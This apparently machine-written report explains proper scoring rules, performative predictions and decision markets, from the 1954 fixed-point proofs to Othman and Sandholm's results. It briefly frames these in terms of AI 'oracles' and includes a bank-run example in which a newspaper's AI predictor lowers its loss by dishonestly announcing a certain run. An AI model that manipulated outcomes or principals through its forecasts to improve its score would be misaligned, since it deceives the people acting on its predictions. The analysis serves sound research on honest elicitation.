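# Decision markets and scoring rules for predictions that influence their own outcomes

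## Scoring forecasts, and what changes when a forecast moves its outcome

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's pay based on the probabilities they announced and the event that then happened. Weather forecasters, economists and operators of prediction markets use such rules to grade forecasts and encourage honest ones. In a decision market, an organisation applies the same idea to choices by opening one market for each action it might take and letting the prices guide its decision.

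Most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event it predicts. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, writing that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes that line as an explicit statement of the usual assumption. The assumption often fails. A forecast of heavy traffic leads drivers to take other roads, and a grim economic forecast changes what investors do. Computer scientists call a prediction that influences its own outcome a performative prediction.

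The problem also matters for a proposal in AI safety to build "oracles", AI systems restricted to answering questions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a scoring rule could be the training objective for such a system, provided the rule still rewards honesty when people act on the answers.

### Paying for an honest probability

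In the literature, the "principal" asks for a forecast and the "expert" provides it. McCarthy (1981), recalling the 1956 paper in a letter, described the principal's first problem as getting a weatherman to reveal his actual subjective probabilities.

If a principal pays an expert the probability that the expert gave to whatever happened, the expert can earn more by exaggerating. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives the example of an expert who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 0.7, cloudy with probability 0.2 and rainy with probability 0.1. On average, the expert earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 by reporting these beliefs honestly and 0.7 by reporting that sun is certain.

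Some notation makes the repair easier to state. Write S(p, i) for the score of an expert who reports the probabilities p when outcome i happens. If the expert's true belief is q, the expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by that belief:

S(p, q) = q₁S(p, 1) + q₂S(p, 2) + … + qₙS(p, n).

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true belief, so that S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every report p and belief q. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score.

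The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic score, or Brier score. For a yes-or-no event it is −(p − y)², where p is the reported probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take an expert who believes 0.5 and reports 0.2. Half the time the event happens and the loss is 0.8² = 0.64; the other half the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The expected loss is 0.34. An honest report of 0.5 loses 0.25 either way. A little algebra gives the general formula:

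expected loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, here 0.3² = 0.09, which the expert can reduce to zero by reporting honestly. The second term depends only on how uncertain the event is, and in ordinary forecasting the expert cannot change it.

The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. An expert who gave the actual outcome probability zero scores minus infinity. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the log score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss developers use to train large language models.

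Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat a score as a reward to maximise. Most of the more recent literature treats it as a loss to minimise, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). This report uses "score" for a quantity to maximise and "loss" for one to minimise.

A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper can give a forecaster little or no reason to be accurate. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flat $5 payment whatever the expert says. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) describes a commuter who can ride, which is worth 4 in any weather, or walk, which is worth 10 under clear skies and 2 in snow. Walking is better when the chance of snow is below 3/4. Suppose the forecaster is paid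 whatever the commuter gets by acting on the forecast. A forecaster who believes the chance of snow is 50 per cent loses nothing by saying 60 per cent, since the commuter walks in both cases. Saying 80 per cent would make the commuter ride and cut the expected payment from 6 to 4. The rule is proper, but it elicits only whether the chance of snow is above or below 3/4, which is all the commuter needs to know to choose.

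### Every proper rule comes from a convex function

Let G(q) = S(q, q) be the expected score of an honest expert whose belief is q. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Apart from technical conditions on infinite scores, a scoring rule is proper exactly when G is convex and the scores come from its tangents:

S(p, i) = G(p) + G′(p) · (δᵢ − p),

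where δᵢ is the forecast that gives outcome i probability 1, and G′ is the slope (the gradient, when there are more than two outcomes). Strict properness corresponds to strict convexity. Gneiting and Raftery credit the result for finitely many outcomes to McCarthy and to the statistician Leonard Savage, and prove a more general version.

The proof starts with a fixed report p. The expected score is then a straight line in the true probability q, because it weights fixed payments by q. Under a proper rule, an honest expert always gets the highest of these lines, so G is the maximum of a family of straight lines and is therefore convex. Conversely, any convex G gives a proper rule when its tangents define the scores. An expert who believes q and reports p expects a score equal to the height of p's tangent at q. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so this score is at most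 G(q), the expected score for honesty.

The earlier numbers fit this picture. For the quadratic score, G(q) = −q(1 − q), and the tangent at the report 0.2 has height −0.16 and slope −0.6. The tangent reaches −0.64 at q = 1, which is the score if the event happens, and −0.04 at q = 0, which is the score if it does not. At the true belief of 0.5, the tangent is at −0.34 and the curve is at −0.25.

Much of the later work turns on the shape of this curve. Gneiting and Raftery call a rule symmetric if relabelling the outcomes leaves the scores unchanged, and both the quadratic and the log score are symmetric. For a yes-or-no event, symmetry makes G a mirror image of itself around 0.5, and a strictly convex curve with that property has its lowest point in the middle and climbs towards both ends. An honest expert therefore expects a quadratic score of −0.25 on a coin toss, −0.09 on an event with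 probability 0.9, and 0 on a certainty. Under the log score G is the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and it has the same shape. **Under a symmetric strictly proper rule, an expert expects to score more when the outcome is easier to predict.**

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, states this for all strictly proper rules, which is slightly too broad. The commuter's rule pays 4 when snow is certain and an average of 6 when the chance of snow is 50%. Adding a very small quadratic score would make that rule strictly proper, and it would still pay more in the 50% case. A principal can always make a rule favor some outcomes in this way by adding a payment that depends only on the outcome. Neyman observes that such a payment keeps the rule proper because the expert has no control over the outcome. An expert who does have some control will see the payment as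 a reward for bringing about the favored outcome. Hudson cares about symmetric rules because they spare the principal from valuing every possible outcome, which is notoriously difficult.

Forecasters tend to score higher when outcomes are easier to predict. When they can't affect the outcomes, this mainly makes their records harder to compare. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different places or seasons are hard to compare, because some weather is easier to forecast. But once an expert can affect which outcomes are likely, the scoring also gives them an incentive to make the outcome more predictable.

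### Many forecasters, one running forecast

A principal who pays several experts separately still has to combine their answers. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes an alternative, the market scoring rule. There is one public forecast at any time, and anyone may replace it. Whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one.

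Suppose a market under the quadratic score opens at 0.5. Ann moves the forecast to 0.7, Ben moves it to 0.9, and the event happens. The three forecasts score −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01, so Ann earns 0.16 and Ben earns 0.08. If the event had not happened, Ann would have lost 0.24 and Ben 0.32. The intermediate scores cancel when the traders' earnings are added up, so the sponsor's total payment depends on the opening and closing forecasts but not on those in between, no matter how many people trade. In this market the payment is at most 0.25.

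The previous forecast is already fixed when a trader arrives, so subtracting its score cannot change which new forecast is best. A strictly proper rule therefore stays strictly proper for each trade taken on its own. The subtraction does change how much the trader expects to earn. If the current price is r and the trader believes the probability is q, an honest trade under the quadratic score has an expected profit of (q − r)², because the uncertainty term q(1 − q) cancels. A trader with a choice of markets would choose the one whose price seems most wrong, even if another market's outcome is more predictable.

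All of this concerns one trade at a time. Chen and colleagues call a trader *myopic* if they maximise the expected score of their current forecast and ignore its effect on later profits. Other traders may find it worthwhile to bluff. Suppose the price is 0.5 and a trader believes the probability is 0.9. Moving the price straight to 0.9 has an expected profit of 0.16. The trader could instead push the price down to 0.2, at an expected loss of 0.33. If others mistake this move for new information and lower the price to 0.1, the trader can then move it to 0.9 for an expected profit of 0.64, which leaves a net expected profit of 0.31. Results showing that a market is proper usually assume myopic traders.

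### Two channels of influence

A forecast can reach its own outcome by two routes, and they raise different problems.

In the first case, a principal uses the forecast to choose an action. Chen and colleagues imagine a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. It asks an expert for a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of the outcome for each action it might take, such as a 2/3 chance of profit from solar and 2/5 from wind. The company then sees the result of only the action it takes, so the expert isn't penalized for lying about the other. The expert also has a motive to lie when one action's outcome is easier to predict. If the true chances of success are 0.5 for one action and 0.25 for another, an honest expert's expected quadratic loss is 0.25 on the first and about 0.19 on the second. A principal who always takes the action with the best forecast (the max rule) would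 choose the first if the expert were honest. The expert does better if the principal chooses the second, and can bring that about by reporting a chance below 0.25 for the first.

In the second channel there is a single published forecast, and the world at large reacts to it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this with a function f: once the expert has announced p, the true probability of the event is f(p). An honest forecast is then a fixed point, one that is still correct after its announcement. Their example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with

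f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent each match the probability of a run that results from announcing them. An expert paid by the quadratic score has no reason to prefer the calm forecast of 10 per cent to the panic forecast of 90 per cent, since both carry an expected loss of 0.09. The expert does better still by dishonestly announcing that a run is certain, which raises its probability to 94.6 per cent and cuts the expected loss to 0.054, the lowest that any report can achieve. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise shows that strictly proper rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world through predictions.

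Conditional forecasts can sometimes turn the second problem into the first. Boeken and colleagues use a stylised epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast therefore prevents the infections and a low one allows them, so no single probability is correct. The pair of forecasts "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's action. It also lets the expert influence which action the government chooses, and Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail even here. Conditional forecasts look much less practical for the bank run, since the "action" is what thousands of depositors separately decide to do.

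Two related problems arise when an expert can influence the outcome directly or has a stake in the decision. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, study the first problem, as when a company's internal market on a product launch tempts an employee to sabotage it. They characterise the proper scoring rules that never make harmful action profitable, and show that with n forecasters, the principal may have to pay on the order of n times as much. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers an expert who cares which decision the principal makes. For example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain is likely enough, in a rented hall, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes a payment that, added to the forecaster's private benefit from the decision,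 equals a proper score. The mayor has to know the size of that benefit to set the payment. With only a rough estimate, the mayor can limit lying but cannot in general rule it out.

Even an expert who commits no sabotage, has no relatives in the hall business and wants only a good score can still gain by using the forecast itself to move the outcome. The question is whether any payment rule for forecasts that people will act on can make telling the truth the forecaster's best policy, and whether the answer is the same when the forecaster is an AI system trained to predict.

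## Can a public prediction come true? The debate of 1928 to 1957

Economists argued about forecasts that affect their own outcomes decades before anyone had a theory of how to pay for them. Oskar Morgenstern, who later wrote *The Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* with John von Neumann, set out the problem in a 1928 book on economic forecasting. He worked on it at Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was predicting business conditions from "ABC curves". Morgenstern thought an economy was too complex for such regular patterns. He also argued that better curves wouldn't solve the problem, because any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman, *Fortune Tellers*, 2014).

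Morgenstern compared forecasting to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess the other's next move, knowing the other is doing the same, and the guessing has no natural stopping point. A forecaster who allows for the public's reaction must change the forecast, and the public will then react to the new one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) write in *Performative Prediction* that Morgenstern saw this as a basic difference between predicting social and natural events.

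People react to forecasts, but their reactions don't necessarily make the forecasts false. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton popularised the idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy. His definition, which *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes, begins with "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", and the new behaviour then makes the false belief true. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail comes true if enough depositors hear it and withdraw their money. A self-defeating prophecy instead prevents what it predicts.

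### The proof of 1954

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a reply in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, who had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which cannot affect events, from a public one, which can. They asked when a public prediction would still come true.

Their model concerned the price of a commodity. Suppliers decide how much to produce according to the price they expect, and a published forecast changes that expectation. A higher expected price leads to more production and so to a lower actual price. Suppose the market price is 150 minus half the price suppliers expect. Without a published forecast, suppliers expect 80, so the price will be 110. A forecaster who privately predicts 110 is right. If the forecaster publishes 110 and everyone believes it, suppliers produce more and the price falls to 95, much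 as Morgenstern feared. But if the forecaster publishes 100 and everyone believes it, the price will be exactly 100.

Simon's paper was about elections, where a poll can help the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). Both papers' arguments are easiest to follow for a single yes-or-no event. As in the bank-run example, the reaction function f(p) is the true probability of the event once an expert has announced p. A forecast is correct if it is a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

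Suppose that f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. Now consider the gap f(p) − p between the true probability and the announced one:

- At p = 0 the gap is f(0), which cannot be negative.
- At p = 1 the gap is f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive.
- As p moves from 0 to 1, the gap therefore goes from zero or above to zero or below. A continuous quantity cannot do this without equalling zero somewhere, and there the forecast is correct.

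The last step is the intermediate value theorem from calculus. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who name the result the GMS theorem after its three discoverers, present it as a drawing exercise. In a square with a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, no one can draw a line from the left side to the right side without leaving the square, lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal.

For a forecast of several numbers at once, such as the chances of five candidates, the proof needs L. E. J. Brouwer's more general theorem. Under this theorem, any continuous function that maps a solid ball into itself has a fixed point, and the same holds for the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. The theorem also requires the range of possible values to be limited. If every forecast of a price led to a price one dollar higher, the reaction would be continuous, but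 no forecast would be right. A modeler has to assume limits on prices, though not on probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1.

Take the reaction function

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p.

Raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by four, so the forecast is mildly self-fulfilling. Announcing 0 leads to a probability of 0.2, announcing 0.5 leads to 0.4, and announcing 1 leads to 0.6. The correct forecast satisfies p = 0.2 + 0.4p, and the only solution is p = 1/3.

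In this example, Morgenstern's endless chain of revisions converges on the correct forecast, 1/3. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 and keeps revising to match the public's latest reaction will announce 0.4, then 0.36, then 0.344. The revisions never end, but each one removes 60 per cent of the remaining distance to 1/3. A forecaster who knows f can skip the chain and solve the equation. If the public reacts more strongly, the revisions can move further and further from the correct forecast, even though one exists. If the market price were 250 minus one and a half times the expected price, a forecast of 100 would be correct, but a forecaster who started at 110 would revise to 85, then 122.5, then 66.25.

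A forecast can even defeat itself and still leave room for a correct one. Chan models an election in which a near-certain prediction keeps the favourite's supporters at home. The further the forecast p is from 0.5, the more the true probability moves back towards 0.5. For a candidate who would win with probability 0.8 if nobody published an extreme forecast, the formula comes to

f(p) = 0.8 − 1.2(p − 0.5)².

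Announcing that the candidate has an 80 per cent chance cuts that chance to about 69 per cent, but announcing 73.4 per cent leaves it unchanged. Three decades after the original proof, Grunberg (1986) drew the same general lesson in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, that in most cases of self-defeating public predictions, at least one correct prediction exists.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that "the major difficulties of predicting in the domain of social phenomena" were those of private prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a public forecaster needs to know much more, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the commodity example, suppose suppliers split the difference between their own expectation of 80 and the published figure. A forecast of 100 now produces a price of 105, and the correct forecast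 is 104. Because the correct forecast depends on how much suppliers trust it, a forecaster who misjudges that trust will publish the wrong number even with a perfect model of supply and demand. Palacio-Vera warns that public forecasters may never find the correct prediction.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, likewise points out that the 1954 papers proved that correct forecasts exist without giving an efficient way to find them. The proofs answered Morgenstern's claim that correct public forecasts are impossible in general, but they were much less help to anyone who had to publish a forecast.

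### Reactions that jump

Continuity carries the whole proof, and some reactions are not continuous. In the epidemic example from Boeken and colleagues, where a forecast above one half triggers distancing that always works, the probability of many infections is

f(p) = 1 if p ≤ 1/2, and f(p) = 0 if p > 1/2.

The graph jumps over the diagonal at p = 1/2, so there is no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues call this predicament by its traditional name, the prophet's dilemma.

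Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon did not claim to cover such cases, but there is dispute over how common they are. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Richard Henshel's 1995 argument that social reactions are seldom continuous, so the theorem rarely applies. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a whole economy under uncertainty and found a different limit. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

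Henshel's objection is strongest when one person or body makes the decision. It can be weaker for elections, although their results also jump, since votes come in whole numbers. If a million voters each change their minds at a slightly different forecast, the result moves by one vote at a time, and some forecast will be within about one vote of the actual result. If half of them change their minds at the same forecast, for example because a newspaper reports only who is ahead, the graph can jump over the diagonal as it does in the epidemic.

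Uncertainty can also smooth out a jump. Suppose the expert in the epidemic example thinks the government's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The expert's probability of many infections then falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.6. This restores a fixed point at 0.5, a forecast that is correct from the expert's point of view because it leaves an even chance that the government will act. Anyone who knew the threshold could still tell that the forecast was wrong.

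Perdomo offers another solution, which is to randomise the forecast. Suppose the expert in the original epidemic example tosses a coin and announces either 49 or 51 per cent. The average forecast is 50 per cent. An outbreak follows every announcement of 49 and no announcement of 51, so outbreaks also occur half the time. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find randomised forecasts that are right on average in this sense and also pass a chosen set of finer tests, even if the reaction to the forecast is not continuous. The algorithm needs only its forecasts and the outcomes that follow them. But the choice of tests matters a great deal. The coin-tossing expert would fail a test that checked the announcements of 49 and 51 separately, because a citizen who hears "49 per cent" faces a certain outbreak.

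### Several correct forecasts at once

A continuous reaction function has at least one fixed point and may have more. The bank run in the previous section had three, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives another example. A founder asks an AI oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that becomes the actual probability, although 0.8 works "only precariously".

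The slope of the reaction function explains why some reactions have one fixed point and others have several. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, the gap f(p) − p falls as p rises and can equal zero only once. The example f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p has a slope of 0.4, so 1/3 is its only fixed point. A reaction that always pushes against the forecast also has at most one, because its slope is negative. Several fixed points require a stretch where the true probability rises faster than the forecast. In the bank run, the slope at 60 per cent is 1.225. An announcement of 61 per cent produces a true probability of about 61.2 per cent, and a forecaster who kept revising to match would drift up towards 90. At 10 and 90 per cent the slope is below 1, so small errors shrink with each revision.

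Palacio-Vera connects these patterns to "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In Palacio-Vera's model, Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion holds only when a significant share of the group are hermits. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even if a correct private one is not, because people coordinate around the forecast. The main obstacle is then a lack of trust in the forecaster.

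Multiple fixed points are a serious problem for the idea that public prediction is no harder than private prediction. A newspaper could know everything about the bank and still not know which of the three correct forecasts to print. Heitzig treats choosing among them as an act by the forecaster, and proposes a fixed rule to remove the choice. Economists met a similar problem after John Muth built on the 1954 proofs in his 1961 theory of rational expectations, in which people's expectations match the economic model's predictions. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* traces the same thinking in the "sunspot" models of the 1980s, where an irrelevant event can determine which of several outcomes occurs because people expect it to. It adds that neither Modigliani nor Simon thought well of rational expectations.

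### The Oedipus effect

The philosopher Karl Popper returned to the general problem in 1957. He called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the story of Oedipus, whose father heard a prophecy about his son and took steps that brought it about. The term covers predictions that prevent an event as well as those that promote it. *How do life, economy and other complex systems escape the heat death?* (2014) quotes a passage in which Popper says that the effect also occurs in physics, though one would expect it only in the social sciences. His reason is that a complete and up-to-date description of one's own state would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end.

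If Popper is right, Morgenstern drew the line between social and natural events in the wrong place. Adolf Grünbaum, another philosopher, cited fire-control systems, the machines that aim guns, as predictors that affect their targets while obeying only natural laws. Grunberg complained in 1986 that writers were using "reflexive prediction" for distinct phenomena. The fixed-point argument doesn't depend on that dispute, since it requires only a function from announcements to outcomes, and either people or machinery can produce the reaction.

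### Accuracy without a motive

The 1954 theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists under certain conditions, but it gives the forecaster no reason to announce that forecast. Suppose an event has probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p when the announced forecast is p, and an expert is paid according to the quadratic score. The correct forecast of 1/3 has an expected loss of about 0.222. Announcing that the event is impossible has a lower expected loss of 0.2, although the event then has a one in five chance of happening.

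People may also learn very little from a correct forecast. Suppose announcements are completely self-fulfilling, so that f(p) = p and every forecast is correct. Announcing 50 per cent gives the event an even chance, while announcing 0 or 100 per cent makes the outcome certain. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster can pass every test of agreement between forecasts and outcomes and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Such a forecaster is performatively stable, in the language of recent machine learning, because no other forecast would do better on the outcomes that the published one produced.

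In 1956, two years after the existence proofs, McCarthy studied the forecaster's incentives, but only for events that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence. In McCarthy's model, the client acts on a weather forecast and receives a payoff that depends on both the action and the weather. The client's action does not affect the weather, so acting on an honest forecast cannot make it wrong, and the forecaster cannot improve a score by changing the outcome.

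McCarthy used the model to study a different incentive. The weatherman could run experiments at some cost, and the client wanted him to run exactly those the client would have chosen at the same cost. McCarthy explained in his 1981 letter to the economist Martin Shubik that the solution amounts to selling the weatherman the client's business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. This result led him to conjecture that when a contractor's actions fully determine how a business turns out, the only way to motivate him fully is to sell him the business. McCarthy was now considering someone who controls the outcome, but he had no precise theorem and told Shubik that he had no present intention of working in the field.

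## Decision markets and the incentive to lie, 1999 to 2010

In McCarthy's model, the client's action could not change the weather. Decision markets, by contrast, are for a principal who wants forecasts because different actions lead to different outcomes. The economist Robin Hanson came up with them as a graduate student at Caltech. In *Policy Markets*, a web page dated 25 April 1996, he considered whether re-electing Bill Clinton would make war more likely. Some traders would bet on war with all bets called off if Clinton lost, and others with all bets called off if he won. Comparing the two prices would show whether traders thought war more likely with Clinton or without him.

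An article setting out the proposal followed in 1999. In a talk that October, *Decision Markets* (1999), Hanson applied it to gun control. Traders buy and sell assets that pay only if a particular policy and a particular result both occur, so no bets need to be cancelled. Suppose a claim to $1 if the government adopts gun control costs 40 cents, and a claim to $1 if it adopts gun control and crime falls costs 24 cents. Dividing 24 by 40 gives a 60 per cent chance that crime falls under gun control. If the same calculation gives 50 per cent without gun control, the prices support adopting it. Hanson suggested similar markets on a company's stock price under its present chief executive and under a new one.

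Hanson (2026), in *My Best Idea*, describes the proposal as combining two much older ideas: speculative markets are good at gathering information, and information is valuable mainly when it informs a decision. Hanson later named the version for governments "futarchy". Critics have long argued over whether the prices in these markets show the effect of a decision or only a correlation with it. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson says the 1999 talk already discussed one source of bias in using the prices to estimate a decision's effect.

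A similar market had already ended by the time Hanson posted the page. In February 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets, a set of small real-money markets at the University of Iowa, opened contracts on how each possible Republican nominee would do against Clinton. One contract paid $1 times the Republican share of the two-party vote if Bob Dole was the nominee, and nothing if he was not. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, report that the prices showed Dole was a weak candidate, and argue that the party could have used them to pick a stronger one. But by mid-March Dole had effectively won the nomination, and the contracts on his rivals were worthless.

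Nobody in Iowa had promised to nominate the candidate with the best price, so traders' bets were unlikely to decide the nominee. When a principal commits to following the prices, a trader can profit by changing the decision. Chen and colleagues note that Hanson proposed decision markets without analysing their incentives. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published the first such analysis in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010).

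### Lies that nobody can check

Othman and Sandholm begin with a single expert and actions that either succeed or fail. The expert reports a success probability for every action. The principal then chooses an action using a decision rule announced in advance, sees the result, and pays the expert. The expert cares which action the principal takes only because it affects the payment.

Their first theorem concerns deterministic decision rules, which always respond to the same forecasts with the same action. No such rule has a strictly proper scoring rule. To see why, take two actions, A and B, and a principal who follows the max rule and so takes whichever has the higher forecast. Compare two reports:

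- A will succeed with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3.
- A will succeed with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4.

Either report leads the principal to take A. Suppose A's true chance is 0.8. Let x be the expected score from reporting 0.3 for B, and y the expected score from reporting 0.4. Neither x nor y depends on B's true chance, because nobody tries B. Strict properness would require x > y if B's true chance were 0.3, and y > x if it were 0.4. No payment formula can satisfy both conditions, even one that uses the expert's whole report.

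Other deterministic rules have the same problem. If the expert can choose from just three probabilities for each of the two actions, there are nine possible reports but only six possible pairs of a chosen action and its forecast. At least two different reports must therefore lead to the same action with the same forecast for it, and the argument above applies to them.

Othman and Sandholm settled for a weaker property, quasi-strict properness. The expert must do strictly worse by lying about the action taken, and must never gain by lying about the others. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, had to adjust the definition to allow for ties. If actions A and B would each succeed half the time, an expert can report 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B without lowering their expected score, since the principal takes B and the report about B is true. The original definition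 treated this harmless lie as a violation. Chen and Kash's version requires a strict incentive for honesty only about actions the principal might take after hearing the report.

### Why symmetric scoring rules fail

Even this weaker property is out of reach for the standard scoring rules if the principal uses the max rule. In Othman and Sandholm's example, A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. The expert's score is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. An honest expert leads the principal to take A, and scores

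1 + log 0.5 ≈ 0.70

whether A succeeds or fails. Now suppose the expert reports 0.2 for A and tells the truth about B. The principal takes B, and the expert expects

0.25 × (1 + log 0.25) + 0.75 × (1 + log 0.75) ≈ 0.756.

The lie halves the principal's chance of success and raises the expert's expected score. The expert also runs no risk of being caught, because the only false statement was about A.

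Othman and Sandholm's fifth theorem gives a necessary condition for preventing this. Let G(q) be an honest expert's expected score when the action taken has success probability q. Under the max rule, a scoring rule can be quasi-strictly proper only if G rises with q.

Suppose instead that G were higher at 0.25 than at 0.5. Whenever the principal had one action with q = 0.25 and another with q = 0.5, the expert could get the higher score by reporting honestly on the worse action and understating q for the better one enough that the principal rejected it. To prevent every such lie, G must never fall as q rises. G cannot stay level either, because the expert has a strict incentive to be honest about the action taken only if G is strictly convex, and a strictly convex curve has no flat stretches.

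The sixth theorem follows almost immediately. Under a symmetric strictly proper rule, G is lowest at 0.5, so it decreases as the probability rises from 0 to 0.5. Every symmetric rule, including the quadratic and log scores, therefore gives an expert some reason to steer the principal towards an action that is nearly certain to fail.

Chen and Kash prove that a quasi-strictly proper scoring rule exists if a principal ranks actions by a strictly convex function of their forecasts and takes the highest. In one of their deliberately strange examples, the principal takes the action whose success probability is furthest from 0.5. The function is then (p − 0.5)², which is the G of the ordinary quadratic score plus 0.25. The quadratic score, a symmetric rule, therefore suits a principal who wants the most predictable action, good or bad. It fails under the max rule because the expert can gain by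 steering the principal to a more predictable action that is less likely to succeed.

### A rule that pays for success

Othman and Sandholm also construct a scoring rule that works. If the expert gave the chosen action a success probability of p, the expert receives

2p − p² if it succeeds, and −p² if it fails.

When the true probability is q, the expected payment is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

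An honest expert sets p = q and expects to earn q², which rises with q, as the fifth theorem requires. In the example, an honest expert now expects 0.5² = 0.25. An expert who understates A's chances to get B chosen, but reports B's truthfully, expects 0.25² = 0.0625. The expert could also get B chosen by exaggerating its chances, but reporting 0.6 for B would bring an expected loss of 0.06.

The formula also shows that no other lie has a higher expected payment than an honest report. An honest report's expected payment is the best action's q². A lie's expected payment is at most the q² of whichever action the expert steers the principal towards, which is no higher than the best action's q².

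This payment is the ordinary quadratic score plus a bonus of 1 for success, since 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p². The bonus would not change what a weather forecaster reports, but it gives an expert whose forecasts determine the principal's action a reason to want that action to succeed.

The bonus has to be large enough to keep G from falling as q rises. With a bonus of 0.5, G(q) = q² − 0.5q, which falls until q reaches 0.25. If the available actions had success chances of 25 and 10 per cent, an honest expert would expect a score of −0.0625, while one who steered the principal to the 10 per cent action would expect −0.04. The smallest bonus that prevents G from falling anywhere is 1. For the log score no finite bonus is enough, because the slope of its G tends to minus infinity as q approaches 0.

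The principal learns the best action and its chance of success, but little else. If B's true chance of success is 0.25, an expert who reports 0.5 for A and 0.49 for B still expects to earn 0.25. This misreport does not hurt a principal who only wants to take the best action, but it matters to one who wants to know how close the decision was or might have to fall back on B. And since the expert now earns more when the action succeeds, a principal might ask why the contract should involve forecasts at all rather than simply pay by results.

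Chen and Kash extend the rule to more than two outcomes. A television network choosing between shows might care whether a show draws under a million viewers, between one and ten million, or more. The network assigns each outcome a value u, which should not be negative, and picks the show with the highest expected value according to the expert's forecasts. If that expected value is U, the network pays the expert 2U × u − U² once it sees the outcome. The same algebra as before shows that the expert does best by reporting U honestly for the best show.

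Chen and Kash call this extended rule quasi-strictly proper, but that term is slightly too strong, because the payment depends on the forecast only through its expected value, U. If the three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, an expert who is certain of the middle outcome loses nothing by reporting an even chance of the best and worst ones, since U is 1 in both cases. So the network can rely on the reported expected value but not on the separate probabilities.

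### Why the repair fails in a market

Hanson wanted to draw on the knowledge of many people, so the natural next step was to run a decision market with the new scoring rule. Under a market scoring rule, a trader who changes the forecasts receives the score of the new forecast for the action taken and pays the score of the old one. The bonus for success appears in both scores and cancels, so the trader's profit is the same as under the ordinary quadratic score.

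More generally, the old score is no longer a fixed cost, as it is in an ordinary prediction market. In a decision market there is a previous forecast for every action, and the trader pays the score of whichever one belongs to the action taken. If the trader believes that an action's true chance is q and moves its price from r to p, the expected profit if the principal takes that action is

(r − q)² − (p − q)².

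The trader makes the most money where the old price was most wrong, but only if the principal takes that action.

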